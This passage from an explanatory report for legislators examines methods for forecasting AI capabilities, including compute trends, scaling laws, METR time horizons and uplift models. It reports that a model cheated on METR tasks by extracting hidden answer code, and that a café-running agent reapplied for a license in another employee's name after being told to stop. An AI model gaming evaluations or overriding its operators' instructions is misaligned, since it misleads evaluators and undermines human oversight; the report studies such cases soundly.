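Counting operations also misses improvements in method, so forecasters use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from more efficient methods. Bengio and colleagues report that methods have been improving about threefold a year, though the data are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. A threefold improvement means developers can reach the same performance with a third of the operations. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, it implies that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, with a range of 10 to 30. Over three years, the range widens to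 between 1,000-fold and 27,000-fold.

Effective compute is also partly a matter of judgment, because it depends on how capability is measured. To say that a new method is worth three times the compute, somebody has to decide that two models are equally capable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that uses effective compute in its own forecasting model, acknowledges this and adds that treating training compute as one number that determines capability is "increasingly fraught". Developers now get much of their improvement from the later stages of training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers.

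A forecaster who extends the trend in compute also needs an anchor, the amount of compute at which the feared capability is supposed to arrive. The best-known attempt to set one is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which used estimates of the human brain's computing power. According to Sarma and colleagues, it put the median date for AGI at around 2050, and versions with newer trend data put it around 2030. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and if compute grows fivefold a year, each factor of ten moves the date by 17 months. Nobody has shown, either, that matching the brain's computing power would produce its abilities.

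### Scaling laws and sudden abilities

The strongest evidence that more compute makes better models comes from scaling laws. These describe how a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls as developers use more compute:

loss = E + a × C^(−b)

C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because some text is unpredictable. The rest is the reducible loss, which is proportional to C^(−b). If b is 0.05, using ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. To halve the reducible loss, a developer would need 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. If training compute grew fivefold each year, reaching that level would take more than eight and a half years.

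Bengio and colleagues report that scaling laws have held while models grew by six orders of magnitude. But these laws are patterns in past data and could break down at larger scales. They also predict a model's loss rather than its usefulness. OpenAI, for example, discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvement was consistent with scaling laws.

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens have nothing to do with any dangerous ability. A model could become much better at finding software vulnerabilities while its average loss barely changed. Errors also compound in a long answer. If all 30 tokens of an answer must be right, raising the accuracy on each token from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from 4% to 74%, so a test that counts only complete answers would make the first model look useless and the second look good.

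Researchers argued over this effect for several years. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored at about chance and larger ones suddenly did well, and called these abilities emergent. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. The same models improved gradually when their answers could earn partial credit.

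Later findings gave each side some support. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a certain level, even when scored on a continuous scale. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues briefly trained small models on a task and used the results to predict whether larger models would acquire the ability without this extra training. Their method worked for models with up to four times as much compute, or about ten months' warning at present growth rates.

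Some jumps in ability have nothing to do with scale. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when prompted to work step by step, and that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. A scaling law therefore supports a forecast that models will keep improving, but a legislature that wants to know when a model could help make a virus needs a trend in performance on tasks closer to that one.

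### How METR measures time horizon

The most widely used output trend is METR's time horizon. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and METR has since enlarged the set of tasks. The procedure, which the evaluator describes in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has four stages:

1. METR hires skilled professionals to complete software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can. The average of their successful times (a geometric mean) becomes the length of the task. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates.
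2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check its successes for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.
4. METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

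The curve in the third stage is a logistic function, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the task's length for a person, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's original calculation gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder. Those two values imply that k is about 0.58. With that k, the curve predicts that success falls gradually, from 97% on one-minute tasks to 50% at 289 minutes and 28% on tasks that take a person 24 hours.

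The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person. People often mistake it for how long an agent can work by itself, but agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 update, enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228. Its doubling time depends heavily on which models are included. The table shows what each estimate implies for tasks that take a person a month of full-time work, or 167 hours. The projections start from Opus 4.5's revised horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, which is about five doublings short of 167 hours.

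| Models included | Doubling time | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 onward | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 onward | 89 days | February 2027 |

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a difference of about two doublings, or nine months at the middle rate. Changing the tasks also changed the trend. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models were the same.

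### The latest horizons and their limits

By mid-2026, models had outgrown the test. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended on how METR treated such attempts:

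- If METR counted them as failures, its usual rule, the horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If it discarded them, the horizon was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If it counted them as successes, the horizon was more than 270 hours.

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Even the strictest result is too imprecise to show which trend is right. Extending the three lines from Opus 4.5 to the date of the evaluation gives horizons of about 11, 17 and 28 hours, all within that result's range of 5 to 40 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, reached at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder, and the fastest line gives about 15 hours for that date. So Mythos fits the fastest trend and Sol, on the usual scoring, fits the slowest, though the two models came out within three months of each other.

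The main technical problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current set, in which only five of the 228 tasks are that long. In the January update, 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. A few lucky successes or faulty tasks can therefore change the result a lot.

METR also measures the horizon only on self-contained tasks that have clear instructions and answers a computer can score. The people it times know as little about the project as a new employee would, so an experienced employee might need much less time for the same task. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judges the quality of the whole result instead of running automatic checks. Other fields show similar exponential growth, but from different starting points.

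Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people who share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate every job. But some feared uses, such as attacking a computer network, resemble the test more than an ordinary job does. An attacker gets clear feedback on success and can keep trying, so a 50% horizon may understate the danger.

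### Exponential or faster

In March 2025, METR compared several curves and found that an exponential, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, fitted the time horizons much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend. It rejected an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because the data showed no slowdown from which to estimate the upper limit. But doubling times have been shorter since 2024, which has reopened the question of which curve fits best.

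One explanation is that growth sped up once, when companies began to train reasoning models, and has been steady since. Epoch's index supports this, since it rose in a straight line both before and after September 2024, and more steeply afterward. If the gains came from rapidly increasing a type of training that started small, they should slow once that training uses much of a company's compute.

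The other explanation is that each doubling is easier than the last. A model may need several new skills, such as planning, to get from one-minute to two-minute tasks, but may only need to use skills it already has for longer to get from one-month to two-month tasks. A system that could correct all its own mistakes would have no maximum task length, a point that an exponential curve never reaches.

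Suppose the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Five doublings then take 536 days, about four months less than the 655 days they would take if the doubling time stayed constant. Ten take 853 days instead of 1,310, a difference of 15 months. Infinitely many doublings would take only 1,310 days in total, so the curve reaches infinity in about three and a half years. Constant and shrinking doubling times therefore give similar forecasts over the period that anyone can check soon, but very different ones for the 2030s.

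Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the scale. Over the same two years, Epoch's index rose roughly linearly while time horizons multiplied. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that capability has no scale like Celsius, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat. One more point on a benchmark might be trivial or separate a harmless model from a dangerous one. A forecaster can still extend the trend in such a measure, but should describe the result as a forecast of that measure and argue separately for what it means.

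### The uplift model of August 2026

The AI Futures Project used to rely mainly on time horizons to forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive. This is an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody knows what time horizon this requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore switched the main method to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

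An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the added speed is uplift minus 1. The simple version of the model assumes that this added speed doubles at regular intervals:

months = D × log2((target − 1) / (present − 1))

D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. The added speed has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Other inputs give other dates:

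| Present uplift | Target uplift | Doubling time | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 25 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | 44 | April 2030 |
| 4 | 20 | 3.5 months | 9 | May 2027 |

The target has a fairly small effect on the answer. Raising it to 32, the figure in the median case of the group's full model, adds less than four months. Doubling time matters more, because the answer is directly proportional to it. Present uplift matters most when it is close to 1, because a small measurement error then causes a large proportional error in the added speed.

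In a comment under the post, a reader makes the more basic objection that uplift multiplies the work of human programmers, so a high value does not show that AI could manage without them. If AI instantly did 95% of the work and people did the rest at their old speed, uplift would be 20, but the company might still be unable to release anything without those people. In its fuller model, the group tries to deal with this by estimating what share of coding tasks AI can do at each level of capability. That estimate depends on a guess about the hardest tasks, for which there is the least evidence.

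In the fuller model, the doubling time can also shorten as automation advances. The forecasters then adjusted the model's results using their own judgment. In August, before a sharp revision in November, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland put the chance of its arriving by October 2070 at 90%. All these dates assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so for a legislature considering a slowdown, they are forecasts of what happens if it does nothing.

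The forecasters found it encouraging that time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the methods share one model of how effective compute grows. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but they disclose that Lifland had already seen the results of the simple uplift model.

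### How much AI speeds up programmers now

The highest estimate of present uplift comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic employees, who reported speedups with a geometric mean of 4x when using Claude Mythos Preview. The lowest comes from METR's experiments, which Lifland and colleagues summarize as 1.04x to 1.2x. Kokotajlo judged the uplift to be 2x, between these estimates, informed by another researcher's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research work as a whole.

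People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In an earlier METR experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, experienced programmers believed that AI was making them more productive when it was slowing them down by 19%. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

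The survey trend has its own weakness, because it compares two different surveys. In September 2025, 30 Anthropic staff who were among the heaviest users of the company's coding tool reported a median uplift of 1.25. About seven months later, another survey of staff gave a geometric mean of 4. On these figures, the added speed (uplift minus 1) grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. If the first group's true uplift had been 1.5, it would have grown only sixfold. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to 5 months in deference to colleagues. They argue that employees' tendency to exaggerate does not affect the trend much unless that tendency has been growing. This is only roughly true, because the formula subtracts 1 from the reported uplift, and the argument would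 fail if enthusiasm for AI inside the company had risen as the models improved.

METR's experiments, by contrast, probably understate how much AI speeds up programmers. In a study METR (2026) reported in February, 10 returning programmers and 47 new ones worked on open-source software, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The new recruits finished tasks about 4% faster with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it. METR (2026) also found that participants kept tasks well suited to AI out of the study, and that some ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

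These numbers also come from different people using different models. METR's participants used the AI of late 2025 on open-source projects, while Anthropic's staff used an unreleased model on the company's own code in early 2026. Both results could be roughly right for their own setting, but neither measures how much faster a leading company's programmers finish the same work with today's best models, which is the number a legislature needs.

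### Checks for a reader of the curve

A projection depends on the dates its data cover. According to Epoch AI, training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 but 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and over five years the first rate gives almost twice as much growth as the second. The projection also depends on its starting date. Bengio and colleagues write in one place that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030, and in another that it would grow about 3,000-fold if the trend continued. At fivefold growth a year, those figures represent three and five years of growth.

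The growth rate of a combined total can rise even if each part grows at a steady rate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. A forecaster who proposes a faster-than-exponential curve should be able to name a cause of the acceleration that will continue.

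The end point needs its own justification. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. At a doubling time of four months, that decision brings the forecast date forward by about six months without any change in the measured trend. A reader can ask what evidence would have led him to choose a higher target.

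The last check is whether anything could slow the trend. Training compute has grown partly because training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that companies will reach this limit around 2027. If runs stop lengthening and companies don't add extra chips to compensate, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Even that is faster than the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales, so the largest training runs would need a rising share of the world's new chips. Epoch AI expects that the top companies may capture a much larger share within a few years, after which growth in their training compute would depend on total chip production.

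Money could limit the growth of training compute before chip supply does. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing for a leading training run cost about $500 million in early 2026. If that cost grows 3.5-fold a year, it would reach about $21 billion in 2029 and $75 billion in 2030. Investors might pay this if AI companies' revenue keeps rising, but a long fall in revenue would be an early warning that growth in compute was about to slow. Even then, AI that speeds up AI research could make capabilities improve faster.

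## Judging progress when the remaining steps are unknown

Anyone who extends a trend to predict when AI will reach a feared capability assumes that the remaining steps will be much like those developers have already taken. Some critics reject that assumption. They accept the measurements and agree that models keep improving, but argue that nobody knows how much progress is still needed.

### The distance to the Moon

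Evans makes this argument by comparing AI with the Apollo program. Its engineers had theories of gravity and rocket engineering. They knew why their rockets did not explode, what would happen if they made one 25% bigger, and how far the rockets had to go. Isaac Newton could in principle have calculated from the Saturn rocket's specifications whether it would reach the Moon. AI developers have no such theories, and they do not know why language models work so well, how much better the models can get, or what general intelligence is.

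Evans asks whether the models will reach AGI and answers "Maybe, yes!", and he does not conclude that it is far away. His argument therefore counts equally against a witness who tells a committee that the danger is decades off and one who names 2028. He thinks surveys of experts do not help, because averaging the guesses of people who do not know produces a precise number without adding knowledge. He also warns that AI scientists' past mistakes do not show that they are wrong now.

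Evans (2025) held the same view a year later. In his slides, *AI eats the world*, he observes that people knew the physical limits of what PCs or smartphones could do within the next year, but do not know the equivalent limits for language models. He also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that AGI "needs multiple further breakthroughs."

Part of Evans's rocket comparison now looks too pessimistic. Scaling laws let developers predict a larger model's loss before they build it, which is a little like knowing what a bigger rocket will do. Evans also wrote that nobody could plot people and ChatGPT on a chart and see when the lines would meet. METR's time horizon does something close to that for software tasks, because it measures task length in human working time. But no theory gives the loss or the time horizon at which a model could run a laboratory or escape its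 developer's control, so forecasters still can't measure how far away those capabilities are.

### The first-step fallacy

Long before language models existed, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a related objection to what he called the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a definition of the fallacy as the belief that AI research has been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI", which makes even a tiny improvement look like a step forward. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

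Mitchell, a computer scientist, restates the fallacy as the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. When a machine performs impressively in one area, people assume the whole field has moved closer to general AI. Her examples of supposed first steps are IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson, and OpenAI's early language model GPT-3. She writes that researchers who reasoned this way kept running into the problem of common sense.

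Calling something a first step assumes that the same path leads to the goal. A monkey climbing a tree does get a few meters closer to the moon, and a chart of its height would rise steadily until it reached the top of the tree. Legislators similarly need to know whether current AI methods will reach a limit before they produce the capability the legislators fear, and they can't tell this from how fast those methods are improving.

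GPT-3 has turned out to be a poor example, however. Mitchell listed conversation among the hardest things for machines, but GPT-3's successors, which use the same basic design, now converse easily, write software and prove theorems. Deep Blue's methods led to nothing so general. GPT-3 improved on many unrelated tasks at once as its developers made it bigger, whereas Deep Blue only played chess. Improvement across many fields is therefore better evidence of a continuum than an impressive result in one, although it does not rule out a ceiling.

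Some researchers at the leading companies openly assume that general intelligence is a continuum. In *What comes after AGI?*, Google DeepMind scientist Genewein (2026) makes this assumption and describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence. New technical paradigms are only one of them. The others are scaling, better coordination between agents, and recursive self-improvement.

### Learning on the job and from few examples

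Critics who name an ability that language models lack are more useful to a legislature than critics who say only that something is missing, because evaluators can test for a named ability. Critics also disagree about how much is missing. According to *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the first AGIs may come from deep learning (the training of large neural networks) but not from language models, while Gary Marcus expects them to combine deep learning with something else.

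One proposed gap is the ability to keep learning after training. Developers normally fix a model's weights before release. The model can keep notes and reread them, but it does not get better at a job over six months as a new employee does. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he argues that the world is too complex for any fixed model of it and that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. Hassabis has also said, according to Sina's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), that lengthening the context (the text a model can consult at once) will not be enough, and that agents need memory and a way to consolidate what they learn without forgetting it.

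The technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what a network learned earlier. Sutton calls this "totally curable". If he is right, continual learning could be both necessary and achievable soon. Some critics think it is much further off. Readers of Astral Codex Ten discuss an argument by the researcher Steven Byrnes that a system that learned by imitating people cannot become a true continual learner. One reader replies that models lack a suitable architecture, and that companies have had little reason to build one while they replace their models every few months.

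An evaluator could test for this ability by giving a model and a newly hired person the same job for six months, using software that neither has seen, and comparing how much each improves. The evaluator would also retest the model's old skills to check whether it had forgotten any.

Evidence from the past year suggests that agents needed continual learning, or learning on the job, less than critics had expected. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, he compared them to a powerful alien tool. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July 2026, the podcast host Wiblin says that agents improved this much with no progress, as far as he could tell, on continual learning or on world models, a system's internal picture of how the world behaves. More data, compute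 and reinforcement learning had made each step less likely to fail. This improvement shows that a model can do about a day's work without learning on the job, but it doesn't show that a model could do a year's work that way.

Learning from few examples is a related gap. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and a person reading 50,000 words a day would need more than 600,000 years to read that much. Wiblin lists efficient learning and coping with situations far from the training data among abilities that may be crucial and hard to train with current methods. Without efficient learning, continual learning would have little practical use. A reader of Astral Codex Ten points out that an agent that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a person picks up in 5 to 10.

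Evaluators can test how quickly a model learns new rules by inventing some after its training has ended and comparing how many examples the model and people need to learn them. The ARC puzzles work roughly this way, and the rise in the winning ARC-AGI-2 score from 24% to 91% in a year is strong evidence that models can now infer a rule from a few examples. It is still unclear whether they can do so with kinds of puzzle that developers have not practiced on. A model also loses what it has worked out when the session ends, unless it writes it down.

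### Planning and reliability

According to Sarma and colleagues, LeCun argues that models that generate text token by token cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack world models, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan. He has proposed a design that would learn by observing the world instead of predicting tokens. In 2024, he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

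The most direct test is to let an AI run something for months. Andon Labs, which runs such experiments, put AI agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Wiblin reports that the café's agent hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them. It applied for an alcohol license in an employee's name and, after being told to stop, applied again in another employee's name. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. The shop's agent handled daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term strategic planning.

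These are two businesses with no human-run equivalents for comparison, and most new cafés fail anyway. But a larger test gave a similar result. AA-Briefcase tests whether models can complete a month's work in fields such as product management, using thousands of disorganized files. At its launch in mid-2026, the best model, Claude Fable, met every requirement on only about 3% of tasks. Wiblin summarized AI's progress at messy work as going from "catastrophic failure to mere failure." Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on freelance projects in November, which suggests that models have improved since, although few of those projects involve months of planning.

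Reliability is easier to quantify. Evans wrote in 2025 that there was no indication that error rates would go away, and Wiblin recalls influential interviews that year about whether AI would have to become 100 times more reliable before it could do significant jobs. To test for 99% reliability, an evaluator needs about 300 consecutive successes, because a system that failed more than 1% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding that many times in a row. Testing for 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000.

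METR's figures show how demanding such a standard is. The curve it first fitted to Claude Opus 4.5 gives a 50% horizon of nearly five hours. If that curve holds at higher success rates, the 99% horizon is only about seven seconds. Raising that to an hour would take nine doublings. At the present rate of one doubling every four months, counting from the model's release in November 2025, AI would do hour-long work reliably around the end of 2028 without any new idea. However, the curve is least trustworthy at such high success rates, because a few faulty tasks can look like the model's errors.

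Retrying helps less than the 50% figure suggests. According to Wiblin, METR's rule of thumb is that a model always succeeds on a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes succeeds on another third, and never succeeds on the rest. Unlimited attempts would therefore raise its success rate to only about two-thirds. That may be enough for an attacker who can choose among many targets, but not for a company that wants to replace its staff.

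### Original research ideas

According to Sina, Hassabis thinks the next hurdle for AI is asking new questions rather than answering harder ones. Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger version of this view, in which language models fall short of AGI and also cannot invent the design that would reach it. People would have to make the breakthrough themselves, however much AI helped with the programming.

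In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Wiblin explains that the model listed possible ways to disprove the conjecture and worked through them until one succeeded. Few mathematicians had tried to disprove it because most believed it was true. The proof also needed a technique from a distant branch of mathematics, and a person who had started on the same approach gave up because it was so laborious.

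Wiblin did not count this as strong evidence that AGI was near. He would be more impressed if a model suddenly found a new way to frame a whole problem. That is a demanding standard, since he also says that human mathematicians usually apply familiar tools methodically. His surprise that AI had not achieved more in mathematics is now out of date, because models have since proved much harder and more famous results.

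But people had posed those problems. Evaluators could test for the ability Hassabis has in mind by having experts rate research questions without knowing whether a model or a scientist proposed each one. A purer test would be to remove a concept, such as angular momentum, from a model's training data and see whether the model reinvents it. This would be difficult because so many later ideas build on any important concept.

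### Counting the steps

Suppose these five abilities are all missing, the feared capability needs every one of them, and each has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If they are independent, the chance of getting all five by then is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If a single advance would produce all of them, and nothing else would produce any, the chance is 50%. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the chance of each ability and still differ by a factor of 16 on the chance of getting all five.

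The truth is probably somewhere in between. If the first step has a 50% chance, and each later one has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing them all is about 20%. Companies now train models heavily on tasks that a computer can check, such as programming. How closely the steps are linked depends partly on whether this training also improves planning and judgment, which Wiblin says outsiders know very little about. If it does, several gaps may close together. Otherwise, models could become superhuman programmers but remain mediocre at running a small business.

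A critic can make almost any forecast look absurd by listing enough uncertain steps and multiplying their probabilities. If ten steps each have an 80% chance, the chance that all of them succeed is only 11%, and a critic can easily count one doubt three times by describing it in different words. The calculation is also wrong if it treats related steps as independent. If developers solve continual learning, they will probably have learned something that helps with planning, so the chance that they solve planning should rise.

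Some steps may also turn out to be unnecessary, as continual learning did for day-long programming tasks. If each of the five independent steps has a 30% chance of being unnecessary, the chance that any given step is either solved or unnecessary rises from 50% to 65%, and the chance that all five are rises from 3% to 12%.

Forecasters make the opposite mistake when they assume that their list is complete. A model might pass all five tests and still fail at the feared task for a reason nobody has named. Common sense was such an obstacle for earlier researchers. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that developers will complete the named steps in time, but also a 40% chance that another step is needed. If developers are only 50% likely to solve that step in time, the overall chance of success falls to 40%.

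Any estimate of the date also depends mostly on the number of steps. If each step takes two years and developers must take them in order, one step takes two years and six take 12, which gives a range of 2028 to 2038 counting from December 2026. Uncertainty about the length of a step matters less. Three steps of 18 months take four and a half years, and three steps of 30 months take seven and a half.

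If each step takes two years, someone who considers every number of remaining steps from one to six equally likely would expect to wait seven years on average. A legislature that heard only this average would not learn that the same estimate implies a one-in-three chance of far more capable AI within five years, because one or two steps would take at most four years.

But developers may not have to take the steps in order. If separate teams could work on all six at once and each took exactly two years, the total would be two years. Realistically, some steps would take longer than others, and the slowest would determine the total. If the times varied randomly around an average of two years, as waiting times for radioactive decay do, the slowest of the six would take about five years on average. Anyone who gives a number of steps should therefore also say which ones depend on others.

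### The case for trusting the trend

Forecasters who trust trends reply that they do not need a list of the remaining steps. Developers did not have one in 2019 either, and time horizons have grown exponentially since then. In that time, developers learned to train chatbots on human feedback and to make models reason step by step before answering. A trend measured over those years already reflects breakthroughs arriving at their usual rate, so it can continue even if nobody knows what the next one will be.

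Astral Codex Ten adds that even a major new paradigm might not take long. Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which the further wait for something is about as long as the wait so far. It corresponds to this formula:

chance of still waiting after t more years = a / (a + t)

Here a is the number of years since the last comparable event. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind language models, in 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote, so a is 9. The formula then gives a 25% chance of an equally important invention within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years.

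The same formula gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years for the next transformer. It uses no information about AI except one date, so the choice of date determines the answer. Counting from the arrival of step-by-step reasoning in 2024 would give a median wait of two years. The next great invention also might not be the one that the feared capability requires. The calculation is a reasonable argument against assuming that a capability is far away because it needs a new paradigm, but it is too weak to support a forecast of a particular year.

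Alexander also argues that new paradigms tend to arrive when old ones stop improving. While language models keep getting better with scale, companies have little reason to gamble on anything else. If progress stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried ideas they already had, and then the trend would resume. More researchers work on AI than ever, which should help offset the difficulty of finding new ideas. But his list of landmarks has nothing between 1967 and 2010. Another 43-year gap is unlikely because researchers had far less computing power then, though a few months is an optimistic estimate for a stall.

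Trends can also change when a breakthrough arrives. Epoch AI's capabilities index began rising more than twice as fast when reasoning models appeared, so someone who extended the earlier rate for two years would have predicted less than half of the actual rise.

A trend is most misleading when it does not measure the ability that AI still lacks. METR's clearly specified tasks capture little of what people gain by learning on the job, because the people it times are new to each project. Wiblin suggests that someone who knew the software well might finish some of the tasks in a tenth of the time. The model's time horizon would be a tenth as long if measured against such a person. If the horizon doubles every four months, that puts the model about 13 months further back on the trend.

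The error grows if the two kinds of ability improve at different rates. Suppose a model can handle one-hour tasks of both the clean and the messy kind, and the feared capability requires 160-hour tasks of both. If the horizon for clean tasks doubles every four months, it will reach 160 hours in about two and a half years. If the horizon for messy tasks doubles once a year, it will take more than seven years. A forecast based only on clean tasks would then be almost five years too early, even if every measurement behind it were accurate. Wiblin says no existing test can show whether the gap between clean and messy work is widening or narrowing.

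Trends in today's models could also give no warning of a different kind of AI. The essay *Foom & Doom 1* argues that developers of such a system might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to take it from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence. A team of 30 could do that in a year or less. The essay acknowledges that this view is unusual, and language models have developed quite differently, through years of expensive and visible scaling. But if the view is right, having only one unknown step left would be a reason for concern, because published benchmarks would not show that someone was about to take it.

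### Forecasting without a map

An analyst who does not know how much progress is still needed can still make a forecast that others can check and correct. The table shows an example forecast for an AI that could run a research program for a year without human help. The percentages are invented, and each applies only if the steps above it succeed.

| Step | What would count as passing | Chance by the end of 2030 |
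|---|---|---|
| Learning on the job | Improves as much as a new employee over six months and keeps its old skills | 70% |
| Learning from few examples | Learns newly invented rules from at most twice as many examples as a person | 85% |
| Long-range planning | Runs a small business at a profit for a year in at least 10 of 20 trials | 85% |
| Reliability | Completes 300 day-long tasks in a row without a serious error | 85% |
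| Original ideas | Proposes research questions that experts rate as highly as those of leading scientists | 90% |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives 39%. Allowing a 30% chance that some unnamed obstacle remains lowers this to 27%. The analyst should also allow for the possibility that the listed steps are unnecessary. If there is a 20% chance that present methods will succeed by 2030 without them, the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.27, or about 42%. No benchmark supports either adjustment, so the analyst should state them separately and let legislators see how changing each one affects the total.

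The forecast also needs dates for review. Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. The case for scaling becomes stronger if the resulting models handle unfamiliar problems, reasoning about causes and long tasks much better than today's, while the case for a missing step becomes stronger if they remain brittle. If training costs grow from about $500 million in early 2026 at the rate Epoch AI reports, the first such run would come around the middle of 2028. Sarma and colleagues also suggest an earlier trigger for review, when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, for anyone relying on long timelines.

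The analyst should set the passing marks before seeing the results, because people tend to decide afterward that whatever a model has just done was never the hard part. If a model passed the on-the-job learning test in 2027, the forecast from the same table would rise from 42% to 51%. An analyst who wanted to keep it at 42% would have to explain which other number had changed and why.

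## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

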